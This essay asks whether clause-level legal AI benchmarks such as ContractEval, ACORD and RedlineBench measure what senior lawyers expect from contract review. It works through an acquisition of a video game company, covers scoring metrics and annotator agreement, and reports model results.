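# Whether clause-level legal benchmarks can match the standards of senior lawyers

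## Contract review by clause, and what a benchmark of it measures

A clause-level legal benchmark scores an AI system on single provisions of a contract. The system receives a contract and a question about it, for instance whether one side may end the agreement if the other changes owner, and must return the clause that answers the question. Law firms usually give this work to their most junior lawyers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models this way in *ContractEval*. They judged the best of them, at that time GPT 4.1 and GPT 4.1 mini, to be close to junior legal assistants, able to find relevant clauses but in need of oversight. They left to others the question of how evaluation could better match "the standards and expectations of senior legal professionals".

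Even a comparison with junior lawyers depends on whether the benchmark matches senior lawyers' standards, because the quality of a junior's work depends on how useful it is to the senior lawyer who checks it. A score against an answer key (the set of labels that a benchmark treats as correct) is relevant to that usefulness only if the questions, the key and the marking resemble the senior's own check.

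### One acquisition and the two lawyers who review it

Liu and colleagues illustrate contract review with a technology company that plans to buy a video game company. Before such a deal closes, the buyer's lawyers carry out due diligence, an investigation of the company for sale (the target), and much of this work is reading the target's contracts. Suppose the target has 100 important contracts, including a licence for the engine its games run on, distribution agreements with online stores, and hosting contracts. The buyer wants to know, among other things, whether the purchase would allow the other party to any of these contracts to end the contract, and how much the target could owe if it broke one.

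A junior lawyer does the first pass. Hotshot's *Private M&A Deal*, a mock acquisition for training law firm associates, divides the work in the usual way: junior associates review contracts and summarise the findings in an email, and midlevel associates revise the purchase agreement. For change-of-control and assignment terms, the junior mostly sorts the contracts. The *Free guide* (2015) from contract review software vendor Kira Systems describes two piles, one for contracts that need the other party's consent, a notice or a payment to stay in force after the deal, and one for contracts that simply continue. For liability, the junior looks for caps on what a party can recover and for breaches exempt from any cap, such as a breach of confidentiality. The senior lawyer gets a list of contracts with the relevant clauses and perhaps a line of comment on each.

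The senior lawyer then has to work out how each entry affects this deal. For example, the engine licence might forbid the game company to assign the contract "by operation of law or otherwise" without the licensor's consent. In a share purchase, the contract stays with the same legal entity and, as Potomac Law explains, such a clause generally does not apply. In an asset purchase, the buyer takes the contracts by assignment and will typically need consent.

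It is harder to tell whether an assignment clause covers a merger. According to Weil's *Mergers and Restrictions on Assignments by "Operation of Law"*, a law firm's note on Delaware case law, courts there generally agree that the words "by operation of law" cover a merger in which the contracting company disappears, but not one in which it survives, because its contract rights are then not transferred. The note concerns a 2020 ruling about a mining company that had sold a property in return for a possible later payment. The seller's new owner merged it into a new entity, which sued for the money. The court held that the assignment clause barred the claim, so the buyer of the mine owed the payment to nobody.

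The senior lawyer may advise a different deal structure, or insist on the licensor's consent before closing. An unfavourable clause may also cause delay or lower the purchase price, according to Duane Morris (2022), in slides for company lawyers. An uncapped liability calls for other remedies. Ciatto, Rubinstein and Suryavanshi (2026), in the practitioners' treatise *Due Diligence in Corporate Transactions*, describe special indemnities, in which the seller promises to cover one named risk, and escrow arrangements, which set aside part of the price. They say the final report to the client must identify the unresolved risks, explain the possible consequences and recommend specific actions or contractual protections. In rare cases, the lawyer advises the client to abandon the purchase.

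### Finding clauses and advising on them

ContractEval uses the dataset that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) published in *CUAD*. It contains 510 commercial contracts in which law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, labelled some 13,000 clauses in 41 categories. The researchers stated that they aimed to automate the lowest level of contract review, which they called "contract analysis", in which a lawyer establishes whether a relevant clause exists, what it says and where it is. At the highest level, "counseling", a lawyer explains what the clause implies for the client's business and for the transaction, and advises on solutions. Counseling depends on the client's industry, business model, priorities and tolerance for risk, and the researchers assigned it to experienced in-house lawyers and law firm partners.

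Liu and colleagues reused CUAD's test contracts and questions, so their benchmark shares this limit. Their instructions describe the model as an assistant that prepares reference materials for senior lawyers, and tell it to return exact sentences from the contract without rephrasing or summarising. A model that noticed that the engine licence causes trouble in an asset purchase but not in a share purchase could not have included that in its answer. The phrase "legal risk identification" in the paper's subtitle overstates what the benchmark tests. The 41 categories include the contract's name, parties and date, and an answer is correct if it gives the right passage, whether or not that passage puts anyone at risk.

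Testing how well a model finds clauses is still worthwhile on its own, because firms separate that work from advising in practice. In *From Data Room to Report*, Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) describe LEXI, a due diligence system they are developing with a German law firm. A language model extracts answers from each document together with the supporting passages. Lawyers confirm, edit or reject the answers, add recommendations and assign risk ratings. When the model later drafts the report, it must accept those ratings and rely only on facts that a lawyer has reviewed. A senior lawyer using such a system has firm expectations of the extraction, even though lawyers still give the advice. A benchmark can therefore fall short in two ways. It can measure clause-finding by a standard that no senior lawyer would use, or readers can take a good score for finding clauses as evidence of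 an ability to advise.

### The parts of a benchmark

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses "benchmark" to mean a dataset paired with a scoring metric. A finer division is more useful here because a senior lawyer could object to any one part and accept the rest.

| Part | What it is | Its form in ContractEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the system has to find or judge | One of 41 fixed questions, such as the one on change of control |
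| Material supplied | What the system can read before it answers | The full text of a single contract |
| Answer key | The labels that count as correct | The passages labelled in CUAD, or an empty label if the contract has no such clause |
| Scoring rule | How an answer earns credit against the key | Chiefly, whether the answer covers the whole labelled passage |
| Grader | Who or what applies the rule | An automatic comparison of texts |
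| Combined score | How single results become one figure | Chiefly F1, a blend of precision and recall, over 4,128 pairs of contract and question |

Other benchmarks make these choices differently. Some require a redraft of a clause, or replace the answer key with a rubric (a list of marking criteria written by experts), and the grader can be a lawyer or another language model. Each choice can change the score even when the model's answers stay the same. In the running case, the model would be given the engine licence but would not be told whether the buyer wants shares or assets, and the combined score would give that licence the same weight as a minor hosting contract.

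*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) borrows the term "construct" from psychology, where it means a trait that nobody can observe directly and that a test is supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that trait. Here the construct would be something like "contract review that a senior lawyer can rely on", and all six parts affect how well the published figure measures it. The paper finds that research on the validity of AI benchmarks remains limited. NIST, the US standards institute, reached a similar view of evaluation practice in general. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

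### Precision, recall and agreement

Suppose 20 of the game company's 100 contracts contain a change-of-control clause. The junior flags 25 contracts, and 18 of them contain one. Precision is the share of flagged contracts that contain the clause, 18 out of 25, or 72%. Recall is the share of contracts with the clause that the junior flagged, 18 out of 20, or 90%. The seven false alarms give the senior lawyer extra reading. The two missed contracts are more serious, because nobody has a reason to open them again before closing.

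Hendrycks and colleagues also considered recall more important than precision, and thought that 80% recall might already be reasonable for some lawyers. In the running case, that would leave four clauses unfound. Whether a senior lawyer would accept this surely depends on which four, but recall alone counts all misses equally. Lawyers know both measures from litigation, where they use them to assess searches of large document collections. In a 2012 opinion reproduced in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, a New York magistrate judge described the goal as higher recall and higher precision than another review method would give, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

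Precision and recall can also be calculated for a single answer. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split a legal answer into separate assertions and tag each one. In the paper's example, an answer about payment terms contains two correct and relevant assertions and one that is accurate but irrelevant, and it omits that the supplier may suspend services if the customer pays late. Precision and recall are both two thirds. Factually wrong assertions go into a separate correctness score.

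Both measures presuppose that somebody knows the right labels. Inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people who label the same material independently give the same label, is a check on that. Let two senior lawyers read 100 assignment clauses and mark those that require consent for the planned deal. Each marks 20, but they have only 12 in common. They also agree on 72 clauses that need no consent, so their raw agreement is 84%, which sounds comfortable. Much of it would arise by chance, however, since two people who each marked 20 clauses at random would agree on about 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

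κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

Experts in other fields agree no better than this invented pair. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), the average kappa between two experts was 0.48, and two language models agreed with the experts slightly more (0.55 and 0.59). The paper calls the result "alignment with a noisy panel" and does not conclude whether the models are adequate judges, because agreement between the experts was below the minimum the researchers had set in advance.

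### Three meanings of "aligned"

The claim that a benchmark is aligned with senior lawyers can mean that its labels, its rankings or its pass/fail decisions match theirs. If the labels match, a senior lawyer would agree when the benchmark marks a passage of the engine licence as a change-of-control clause. If the rankings match, the benchmark puts AI systems in the same order as a senior lawyer would after reading their work. If the decisions match, a senior lawyer would accept a passing answer as it stands and would correct or reject a failing one.

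Judges can disagree on the labels for individual items and still rank systems similarly. In *ProactBench* (2026), three language models judged the same material. Their labels agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.46), but their rankings of the tested systems were much closer, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.89, where 1 would be the same order. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports the same pattern for search engines. On two test collections, a crude labelling method agreed poorly with the official labels but still ranked the systems much as those labels did. Mistakes on single items can cancel out over many items if they do not favour one system.

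A measure that has little to do with quality can also produce a good ranking. For *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), two experts accepted or rejected mathematical statements that six AI systems had translated into a formal computer language. Ranking the systems by the share of their statements that compiled gave almost the same order as the experts' judgments (a correlation of 0.99), although a statement can compile without meaning the right thing. *SHADOWBENCH* calls the ranking a coarse test because the systems were so far apart, with compile rates from 4.5% to 55.6%. A law firm choosing between two products of similar quality would learn little from such agreement, and nothing about whether it can rely on a particular answer.

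Decisions are closest to a senior lawyer's daily work, and they can differ from labels in both directions. Suppose a senior lawyer receives two notes from juniors on the engine licence. One quotes the whole assignment clause and accidentally includes the unrelated sentence after it. This note loses marks under a scoring rule that penalises surplus words, but the senior accepts it. The other note quotes the clause but omits the words "by operation of law". Nearly all of its text overlaps with the answer key, so it passes under a rule that requires only substantial overlap. The senior still has to correct it, because in a merger those words can decide whether the buyer needs the licensor's consent.

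Evidence on decisions is harder to find, although systems such as LEXI could produce it as a by-product, since lawyers confirm, edit or reject each proposed answer. Hübers and colleagues have so far published only a check of 41 answers by one human expert on extraction. All 41 matched the reference annotations, but the expert did not check the supporting passages, and Hübers and colleagues consider the sample too small for a robust estimate of accuracy. They propose that a larger evaluation also record how often and how lawyers edit the answers.

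## What senior lawyers expect from a junior's contract review

Most records of which contract reviews senior lawyers accept or send back stay inside law firms. The public evidence of what senior lawyers expect is less direct, and consists of professional rules that make them answerable for a junior's work, surveys of the profession, and lawyers' written comments on particular clauses.

### The duty to supervise

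US states write their own rules of conduct for lawyers, usually following the American Bar Association's model rules. Under the model's *Rule 5.1* (2019), partners must make reasonable efforts to set up measures that give reasonable assurance that every lawyer in the firm follows the rules. A junior's direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the junior follows them. Supervisors are also responsible for a junior's breach if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to prevent or limit the harm and took no reasonable action. *Rule 5.3* (2022) extends the same duties to the work of paralegals and other nonlawyers.

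Kansas has adopted both rules in the same words and publishes comments with them. According to the comments on the Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*, lawyers should be responsible for their assistants' work product, and their supervision should take into account that assistants have no legal training and face no professional discipline. The effort a lawyer must make when using an outside service depends partly on the provider's experience and reputation and the nature of the work.

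These texts do not mention software that reads contracts. The nearest example in the comments is a document management company that builds a database for a complex lawsuit. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which offers guidance on applying the existing rules to generative AI. As the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026) summarises the opinion, a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review could breach the duty to represent clients competently.

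The comments on the Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers* state that supervision does not alter each lawyer's personal duty to follow the rules. A junior lawyer who reviews the engine licence therefore has their own professional duties. An AI system has none, so the responsibility stays entirely with the lawyers who use it.

The rules establish who is responsible, but they set no standard of quality for contract review. They don't specify how many change-of-control clauses a junior may miss, and words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" make the amount of checking depend on the circumstances. The rules do affect the form of the work, because a senior lawyer who has to verify a junior's list needs to see the passage behind each entry. Without those passages, the senior lawyer would have to read the contract again. How much of the list to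 verify depends on how often the junior or system is wrong, a figure that a good benchmark could supply.

### What lawyers want from juniors in general

In *Identification, Development and Validation of Predictors for Successful Lawyering*, Shultz and Zedeck (2009) reported on nine years of research into what makes a lawyer effective. They first held interviews and focus groups with students, faculty and alumni of Berkeley's law school, and with judges and clients. From these they drew 26 factors, including legal analysis and stress management, and about 715 examples of good and bad performance. More than 2,000 alumni rated the examples on a scale from poor to excellent. Shultz and Zedeck then built a scale for each factor, based on the ratings and how closely the alumni agreed. A supervisor who uses such a scale can compare a junior's conduct with concrete examples instead of deciding alone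 what "above average" means.

Several of the factors bear on contract review. Under analysis and reasoning, *Lawyer Effectiveness Before, During and After Law School* (Shultz and Zedeck, 2023) lists behaviours such as selecting legally significant facts, assessing differences in law between jurisdictions, and putting what the client wants into a legal framework. A junior who did this with the engine licence would check which state's law governs it and ask whether the buyer plans a share purchase, an asset purchase or a merger. Practical judgment is a separate factor, which *26 Lawyering Effectiveness Factors* (Shultz and Zedeck, 2018) defines as determining effective and realistic approaches to problems.

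About 1,100 alumni of two Californian law schools took a battery of tests, and they, their supervisors and their peers rated their work on the project's new scales. *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, by Shultz and Zedeck, reports that the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, had a correlation of 0.42 with first-year grades. It predicted only eight of the 26 factors of performance at work, two of them negatively, and its highest correlation with any factor was 0.15. A test that described a work situation and asked for the best response did somewhat better, with correlations between about 0.1 and the low 0.2s on 24 factors. The sample probably lowered the LSAT's correlations somewhat, because law schools had already selected these people partly by their LSAT scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers correlations. Even so, the results are a warning to test designers that a test may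 predict other test results fairly well but predict supervisors' ratings of work poorly.

*The Whole Lawyer and the Character Quotient* (Gerkman and Cornett, 2016) reports a survey specifically about new lawyers by IAALS, a research centre at the University of Denver. The survey went to an estimated 780,694 lawyers in late 2014 and early 2015 and received 24,137 valid responses. For each of 147 skills and qualities, respondents chose whether a new lawyer needs it immediately in the first year of work, must acquire it over time, benefits from it without needing it, or has no use for it.

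Most respondents expected new lawyers to work carefully from the start. Attention to detail was an immediate need for 88%, as was identifying relevant facts, legal issues and gaps in the information for 71%. Three quarters expected new lawyers to understand when to involve a supervisor or seek advice. High-quality work was an immediate need for 72%, while fewer than half said the same of producing a large amount of work.

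Juniors could learn to judge risk later. Among lawyers with a transactional practice, 70% said choosing ways to reduce risk was a skill to acquire over time, and 67% said the same of assessing whether a deal is sound. This fits the division of labour in the game company's sale, where the junior sorts the contracts and the senior decides whether to insist on a consent or settle for an indemnity. But the junior still needs to know when to ask and to notice what is missing, and a test that accepts only quoted passages doesn't assess either skill.

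Neither project studied contract review specifically. Nearly nine in ten respondents want attention to detail, but that does not show whether a senior lawyer would prefer a junior who flags seven harmless contracts or one who misses two dangerous ones. Respondents could also call as many qualities necessary as they liked, whereas a reviewer has to balance thoroughness against time and fees. The samples also have problems. Only about 3% of the lawyers IAALS tried to reach replied, and not all of them were senior. Shultz and Zedeck relied heavily on graduates of one law school. Both projects predate generative AI, and many of the qualities they cover, such as integrity or honouring commitments, have no obvious counterpart in software.

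### How lawyers rate clauses in ACORD

*ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for testing search systems that help lawyers draft contracts. Lawyers usually draft a complicated clause by finding a good one in an earlier contract, known as a precedent, and adapting it. The dataset contains 114 queries written by legal experts, such as "mutual liability cap" or "termination for convenience", and a system has to rank clauses by how well they answer each query.

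The answer key is a scale of one to five stars:

| Stars | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does not answer the query and is of no use |
| 2 | Does not answer the query but contains language that could help the drafter |
| 3 | Answers the query but has defects |
| 4 | Answers the query clearly and concisely, with all necessary elements |
| 5 | Meets the four-star standard and adds further helpful legal concepts |

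Under the rubric, a clause may get only three stars if, for example, it is too long, lacks concepts that such clauses normally contain, departs from standard legal language, unfairly favours one side, or is unclear. A simple relevance label would group three-, four- and five-star clauses together, so it would not capture these defects.

Scores fall sharply as the standard for a good clause rises. Wang and colleagues measured how many good clauses a system placed among its top five results, with an adjustment for queries that have few good clauses. A keyword search with results reordered by GPT-4o scored 81% when every relevant clause counted, 60% when only clauses with four or five stars counted, and 17% when only five-star clauses counted. Newer models would probably do better on all three measures. The researchers consider the stricter measures more meaningful, because users without much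 legal expertise may mistake a three-star clause for a good template and end up with a poor contract.

The dataset has more than 126,000 pairs of query and clause. The researchers gave 123,168 of them one star without having lawyers rate them individually, because the clause came from a different category than the query. Two experienced attorneys and one student rated each of the remaining 3,500 or so pairs, and the final score is the average of the three ratings. If the ratings were more than two stars apart, or the raters disagreed on whether the clause was relevant, a panel of three to six experienced attorneys reviewed the scores and brought them closer together.

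Wang and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 21%, which covers significant differences in score and differences over relevance. In effect, this figure measures only disagreement about relevance, because a gap of more than two stars always puts one rater on each side of the line between relevant and irrelevant. The raters may have differed over quality much more often. If one attorney considers a clause defective and gives it three stars, and another considers it exemplary and gives it five, the panel would not review their scores, because they are only two stars apart and both ratings count as relevant. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the lawyers' individual experience, their industry and their reading of the query, and regard the relative order of clauses as less uncertain than the exact ratings.

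### A liability cap with the lawyers' corrections

Wang and colleagues print a liability cap that a language model wrote for a sale contract, with attorneys' corrections and notes, to show why drafters need good precedents. The first section limits the seller's total liability to the purchase price. The second lists exceptions to the cap, including fraud and breach of confidentiality. The third excludes indirect damages, and the fourth states that these limits are fundamental to the bargain and that the price reflects them.

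The most serious correction concerns the opening words, "Notwithstanding any provision to the contrary in this Agreement", which give the cap priority over everything else in the contract, including the exceptions in the next section. Suppose the price is $1 million and the seller leaks confidential data, which costs the buyer $5 million. The exceptions allow the buyer to claim the full loss, but the seller can argue from the opening words that the cap prevails and that it owes at most $1 million. The attorneys replaced the phrase with "Except as set forth in Section [Number] below", which gives the exceptions priority. A lawyer would notice the conflict only by reading the two sections together.

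Another note concerns the amount of the cap, which the model had tied to the purchase price "paid" by the buyer. If the buyer has paid only a $100,000 deposit towards the $1 million when the seller fails to deliver, the cap is $100,000. The attorneys extended the cap to cover amounts payable as well. A seller's lawyer might be happy with the lower figure, so whether the model's wording is a defect depends partly on the client. ACORD's rubric treats one-sidedness as a flaw, yet eight of its 114 queries ask for clauses that favour the seller or the buyer.

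The attorneys also objected to the fourth section, which they called uncommon in commercial contracts and unclear in its purpose. Even if an unexplained provision is harmless, the other side's lawyers will ask what it is for, and in a dispute a court may try to give it some effect. This objection is weaker than the other two. Elsewhere in the same paper, a clause with an average rating of 4.67 stars ends with a rather similar sentence, in which the parties agree that the section is a reasonable allocation of risk. Another group of lawyers might not have objected to the model's fourth section.

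The other two notes are minor. One is to replace the section number 1 with a placeholder, since a liability cap would never be the first section of a contract. The other is that lawyers often put the exceptions in the same sentence as the cap, though a separate list "is not wrong". The five notes therefore range in importance from a possible loss of $4 million, in the example above, to a matter of layout.

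The notes concern drafting, and they cover only one clause written by an older model. But the same reading skills apply if this cap appears in one of the game company's distribution agreements during due diligence. A junior who labels the first section a cap on liability is correct, but the senior lawyer has to tell the buyer how much the target could owe. For that, the senior lawyer also needs to know that the exceptions may remove the cap and that the contract is ambiguous about which section prevails.

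### Expectations that a clause label can and cannot express

The evidence supports a few expectations. A clause label here marks a passage as the answer to a question or records that the contract has no such passage.

| Expectation | Main support | Can a clause label express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: the review finds every relevant clause | Demand for attention to detail in the IAALS survey | Yes, if the answer key is itself complete |
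| Checkability: each finding comes with its source passage | The duty to supervise and verify | Yes |
| Materiality: serious points stand out from minor ones | The factor "analysis and reasoning" in Shultz and Zedeck; the range of the notes on the liability cap | No |
| Fit with the client's position | ACORD's queries for clauses that favour one side | Only if the question names the side |
| Consistency with the rest of the contract | The correction to the cap's opening words | Partly: it can include a related section but cannot explain which one prevails |
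| Flagged doubt: the junior reports gaps and asks when unsure | The IAALS answers on information gaps and on involving a supervisor | No |
| Brevity | ACORD's lower rating for clauses that are too long | Partly: a scoring rule can penalise surplus text |

The evidence that senior lawyers expect a brief review is the most indirect, because ACORD's raters judged the length of clauses, not reviews. There is better evidence that senior lawyers expect a junior to flag doubt, and this is the expectation that clause labels handle worst. Suppose the engine licence refers to a schedule of transfer restrictions that the seller has not supplied. A careful junior would report that the answer is unknown and ask for the schedule. The answer key of a benchmark such as ContractEval has no label for that report, so the junior would get no credit for it.

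## The questions a benchmark asks and the deal facts it leaves out

A senior lawyer who asks a junior to review a contract usually explains who the client is and what it wants from the deal. Benchmarks vary in how much of this they supply. ContractEval uses the same questions for every contract. Other benchmarks supply a client's preferred wording and test whether a system can spot and correct clauses that depart from it. A few have the system act for a named client in the middle of a negotiation. The system may receive a playbook, the client's written list of acceptable, negotiable and unacceptable terms, and must produce a redline, a copy of the contract marked with proposed insertions and deletions.

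The tasks partly reflect different stages of legal work. According to *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), a paper on automated contract analysis, playbooks often guide the review of the other side's drafts before signature, while due diligence involves searching signed contracts for anomalies such as a non-standard limitation of liability. A fixed question suits due diligence better because nobody is redrafting the clause, but a reviewer still needs a standard against which to judge the limitation.

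### One liability cap in three tasks

Wang and colleagues reproduce a liability cap that lawyers rated four stars out of five. The cap comes from a reseller agreement and limits each party's total liability to the amounts paid or payable by the reseller in the twelve months before the claim. It does not apply to breach of confidentiality, infringement of intellectual property, or losses that a party has promised to cover (its indemnification obligations). Suppose the game company has this clause in a contract with an online store that resells its games, and the store has paid $300,000 over the past year.

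ContractEval's question on caps is whether the contract includes "a cap on liability upon the breach of a party's obligation". This clause is the correct answer. It is also a correct answer to the question on uncapped liability, which covers contracts that remove the limit for only one type of breach. Neither answer depends on whether the client is the game company, the store or the technology company that wants to buy the game company. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, includes similar questions but gives the system only a single clause, so it cannot consult the rest of the contract.

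The rest of the contract can greatly change the effect of the cap. Suppose another section obliges the game company to indemnify the store for any loss caused by a breach of the agreement. Indemnification obligations are exempt from the cap, so the store could argue that almost all its claims are exempt too. The game company could then owe far more than $300,000. Wang and colleagues point out that references between clauses often lead to sections several pages away. ContractEval supplies the full contract, but its answer key would still contain only the passages that mention a cap or its absence.

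Checking the clause against a standard brings in some of the client's preferences. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a method in which a language model splits the standard into key concepts and decides whether the contract contains each one. The model can then check in reverse for anything in the contract that the standard lacks. If the game company's standard is a mutual cap at twelve months' payments, with an exception for breach of confidentiality, the store's clause passes the first check because it contains all of these concepts. Only the reverse check finds the clause's extra exceptions for infringement and indemnities.

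The corrected clause depends on whose standard the benchmark supplies. The game company's standard would lead a system to delete the two extra exceptions. The store's standard might require them, because players or rival studios could sue the store over a game that infringes someone's rights. A system can therefore learn from the standard which side it is on, but not how much the client would give up to get its preferred wording.

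That is often the main question in a live negotiation. The table gives plausible responses under different facts at the point when the store had just sent the clause in a draft and the game company had not yet signed.

| Fact about the deal | What a lawyer might do with the clause |
|---|---|
| The client is the game company | Try to delete or limit the exceptions for infringement and indemnities, since it supplies the games and is more likely to face such claims |
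| The client is the store | Keep the exceptions and perhaps ask for a higher cap, if its losses could exceed a year's payments |
| The game company badly needs this store, which has many other suppliers | Acting for the game company, accept the exceptions in principle and ask only for an upper limit on the indemnities |
| The deal is ten times larger | Acting for the game company, consider a fixed maximum, because the cap would otherwise rise to $3 million with the payments |
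| The indemnity section covers any breach of the agreement | Acting for the game company, narrow that section first, because the cap gives little protection until then |

Other lawyers might respond differently, but any competent lawyer would ask for these facts before choosing a response. The answer to ContractEval's question, however, is the same in every row.

Some of the facts may be outside both the contract and the playbook. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 500 contracting tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. In one task, the other side has returned a heavily negotiated services agreement with new demands, including a data-breach indemnity above the general liability cap. The system also receives earlier drafts, a playbook, and emails that record concessions. It has to accept points the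 parties already agree on, negotiate those within its authority, reject clearly unacceptable demands, and refer the hardest ones to a human. If an email showed that the game company had already conceded the exception for infringement, deleting that exception from the next draft would reopen a settled point, even if the deletion matched the company's standard.

### Checking and correcting against a standard

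Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, built the *ContractLaw Benchmark* with the contract software firm SpeedLegal. Its three kinds of task cover non-disclosure, data processing, master services, sales and employment agreements. The first, extraction, resembles ContractEval's task. In matching, the model receives an excerpt and a standard text and decides whether to flag the excerpt. In correction, the model rewrites the excerpt to meet the standard, as a lawyer might before sending the contract back to the other side.

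Vals AI gives an example of correction from a non-disclosure agreement. The answer Vals AI wanted would keep the agreement in force for three years or until the parties sign a definitive agreement, whichever comes first. Claude 3 Opus failed because it essentially copied the standard text, which contained only the three-year term. Llama 3.1 405B gave a longer answer with both parts and passed. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can adapt a standard to an existing contract, but a senior lawyer might also ask which party is the client. A company that has disclosed secrets may not want its protection to end when the parties sign a definitive agreement, unless that agreement also protects the secrets.

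The scores are now mostly of historical interest. In spring 2025, Llama 3.1 405B led with 75.2%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 74.0%, and correction was the hardest task. The last numerical score for a new model on this benchmark in Vals AI's *Updates* (2025) is Grok 4's 66.0%, from July 2025.

The older results still give some evidence that success on one legal test doesn't carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on LegalBench when Vals AI tested it in March 2025, but it scored 64.7% on the contract benchmark and ranked 34th of 57 models. Differences in legal skill may not fully explain such gaps. Vals AI reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro did very poorly on correction because its answers were too wordy. The company had no explanation for why o1 Preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, gave the wrong label so often in matching.

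A test in *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper on a language model for Japanese law, gives a model a scenario and a clause proposed by the other side, and asks it to list the risks for the client, suggest negotiation points and rewrite the clause. A language model marks the answer against three to six points drawn from official commentary. The open models in the study covered between 17% and 27% of these points, and Claude Opus covered 47.5%. The paper's own model did worst on clauses that the researchers had tilted against the client. It did much better at writing a whole contract from a term sheet, a list of the agreed terms, scoring 83%. The drafting test used only six contracts, and its scores are not directly comparable with those for clause review. But a drafter is told what the contract must contain, whereas a reviewer has to work out what is wrong or missing.

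### RedlineBench

The law firm Crosby and micro1, a company that supplies expert-made data for AI development, built RedlineBench to test this kind of judgment over a whole negotiation, and launched it in June 2026. Its contracts are master services agreements, which set the general terms of a customer's subscription to online software. The vendor is always AgentCo, a fictional start-up that sells an AI product to human resources departments.

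In one scenario, a large customer sends its own template and AgentCo proposes the first changes. In another, AgentCo sends its template and the customer makes the first changes. In the last scenario, the deal is about ten times larger, and AgentCo's lawyers have instructions that the company must win it. The customer sends a general services agreement, which AgentCo must adapt to software without making so many changes that it endangers the deal.

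Each negotiation has four turns, and the two sides alternate. The system receives the contract as a Word document, a brief on the scenario and its own side's playbook, but not the other side's. From the second turn on, the document contains a lawyer's redline from the previous turn. The system edits the document and returns it.

Lawyers first did the same work themselves. They produced a redline for each turn and wrote criteria for the decisions they considered most important. A panel of three language models later used these criteria to mark the systems' redlines. The criteria fall into five groups:

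| Dimension | Share of criteria | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal correctness | 25.7% | A change conflicts with another part of the contract |
| Adherence to commercial context | 33.4% | A proposal exceeds the client's budget |
| Negotiation quality | 17.0% | The redline gives up an important term too easily |
| Counterparty acceptance prediction | 10.2% | The other side would obviously refuse the proposal |
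| Deal-closing orientation | 13.7% | Minor edits prolong the negotiation |

Only about a quarter of the criteria therefore concern legal correctness. Most of the rest would be hard to apply without facts about the client or the state of the negotiation.

A single lawyer's habits could easily distort such criteria. To reduce this risk, several lawyers started each scenario independently, and others then responded to their redlines, so each negotiation branched into different versions. The branches also let micro1 measure consensus by grouping criteria that addressed the same part of the contract and pushed it in the same general direction. Each group's consensus score depended on how many lawyers raised the point, how much weight they gave it and how consistently they agreed on the direction. Consensus was strongest on the opening turn. At the start of the largest deal, for example, several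 lawyers independently changed the limitation of liability in the same direction. Later in the negotiations, the lawyers disagreed more about which concessions mattered.

### What the models did

The overall score gives equal weight to each of the twelve combinations of scenario and turn, so that turns with many criteria do not dominate. Claude Fable 5's score comes from a single run because access was restricted, while the other models' scores are averages of three runs.

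| | Overall | Opening turn | Later turns | Average edit, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 55.3–58.5% | 510 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 53.7–58.8% | 318 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 50.7–55.7% | 518 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 50.0–58.8% | 464 |
| Lawyers | – | – | – | 101 |

All four models did worst on the opening turn, where the lawyers agreed most about what mattered. This weakens the objection that the models lost marks only because the criteria reflected personal taste. According to micro1, models are worse at choosing which issues to raise in a clean contract than at responding to issues the other side has raised.

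Some of the improvement on later turns may also come from criteria that are easier to pass, rather than from a better grasp of the negotiation. The opening turn has no changes to accept, but from the second turn some criteria require the system to accept one of the other side's changes and others require it to reject one. The models passed between 80% and 99% of the "accept" criteria on every turn, but only 6% to 50% of the "reject" criteria. A system could presumably pass many "accept" criteria by leaving the other side's text alone.

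The same habit helps explain the high scores for deal-closing orientation, which ranged from 82.5% to 86.2%, compared with 41.2% to 57.1% on the other four dimensions. The makers warn that the deal-closing scores reflect a strong tendency to accept changes, not skill at closing deals. The instructions encouraged agreement in the must-win scenario, but the tendency was also clear in the other two. If the store added an uncapped indemnity to its contract with the game company, a system with this habit might leave it in. A senior lawyer who skimmed the redline could easily miss it, because an accepted change attracts less attention than a new one.

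Models also scored between 4.3 and 8.4 percentage points lower when they acted for AgentCo than for its customers. micro1 attributes this to AgentCo's weaker position as the vendor, since its lawyer has to protect the company without endangering the deal. The explanation is plausible, but the lawyers wrote different criteria for each side, and AgentCo's may have been harder to meet.

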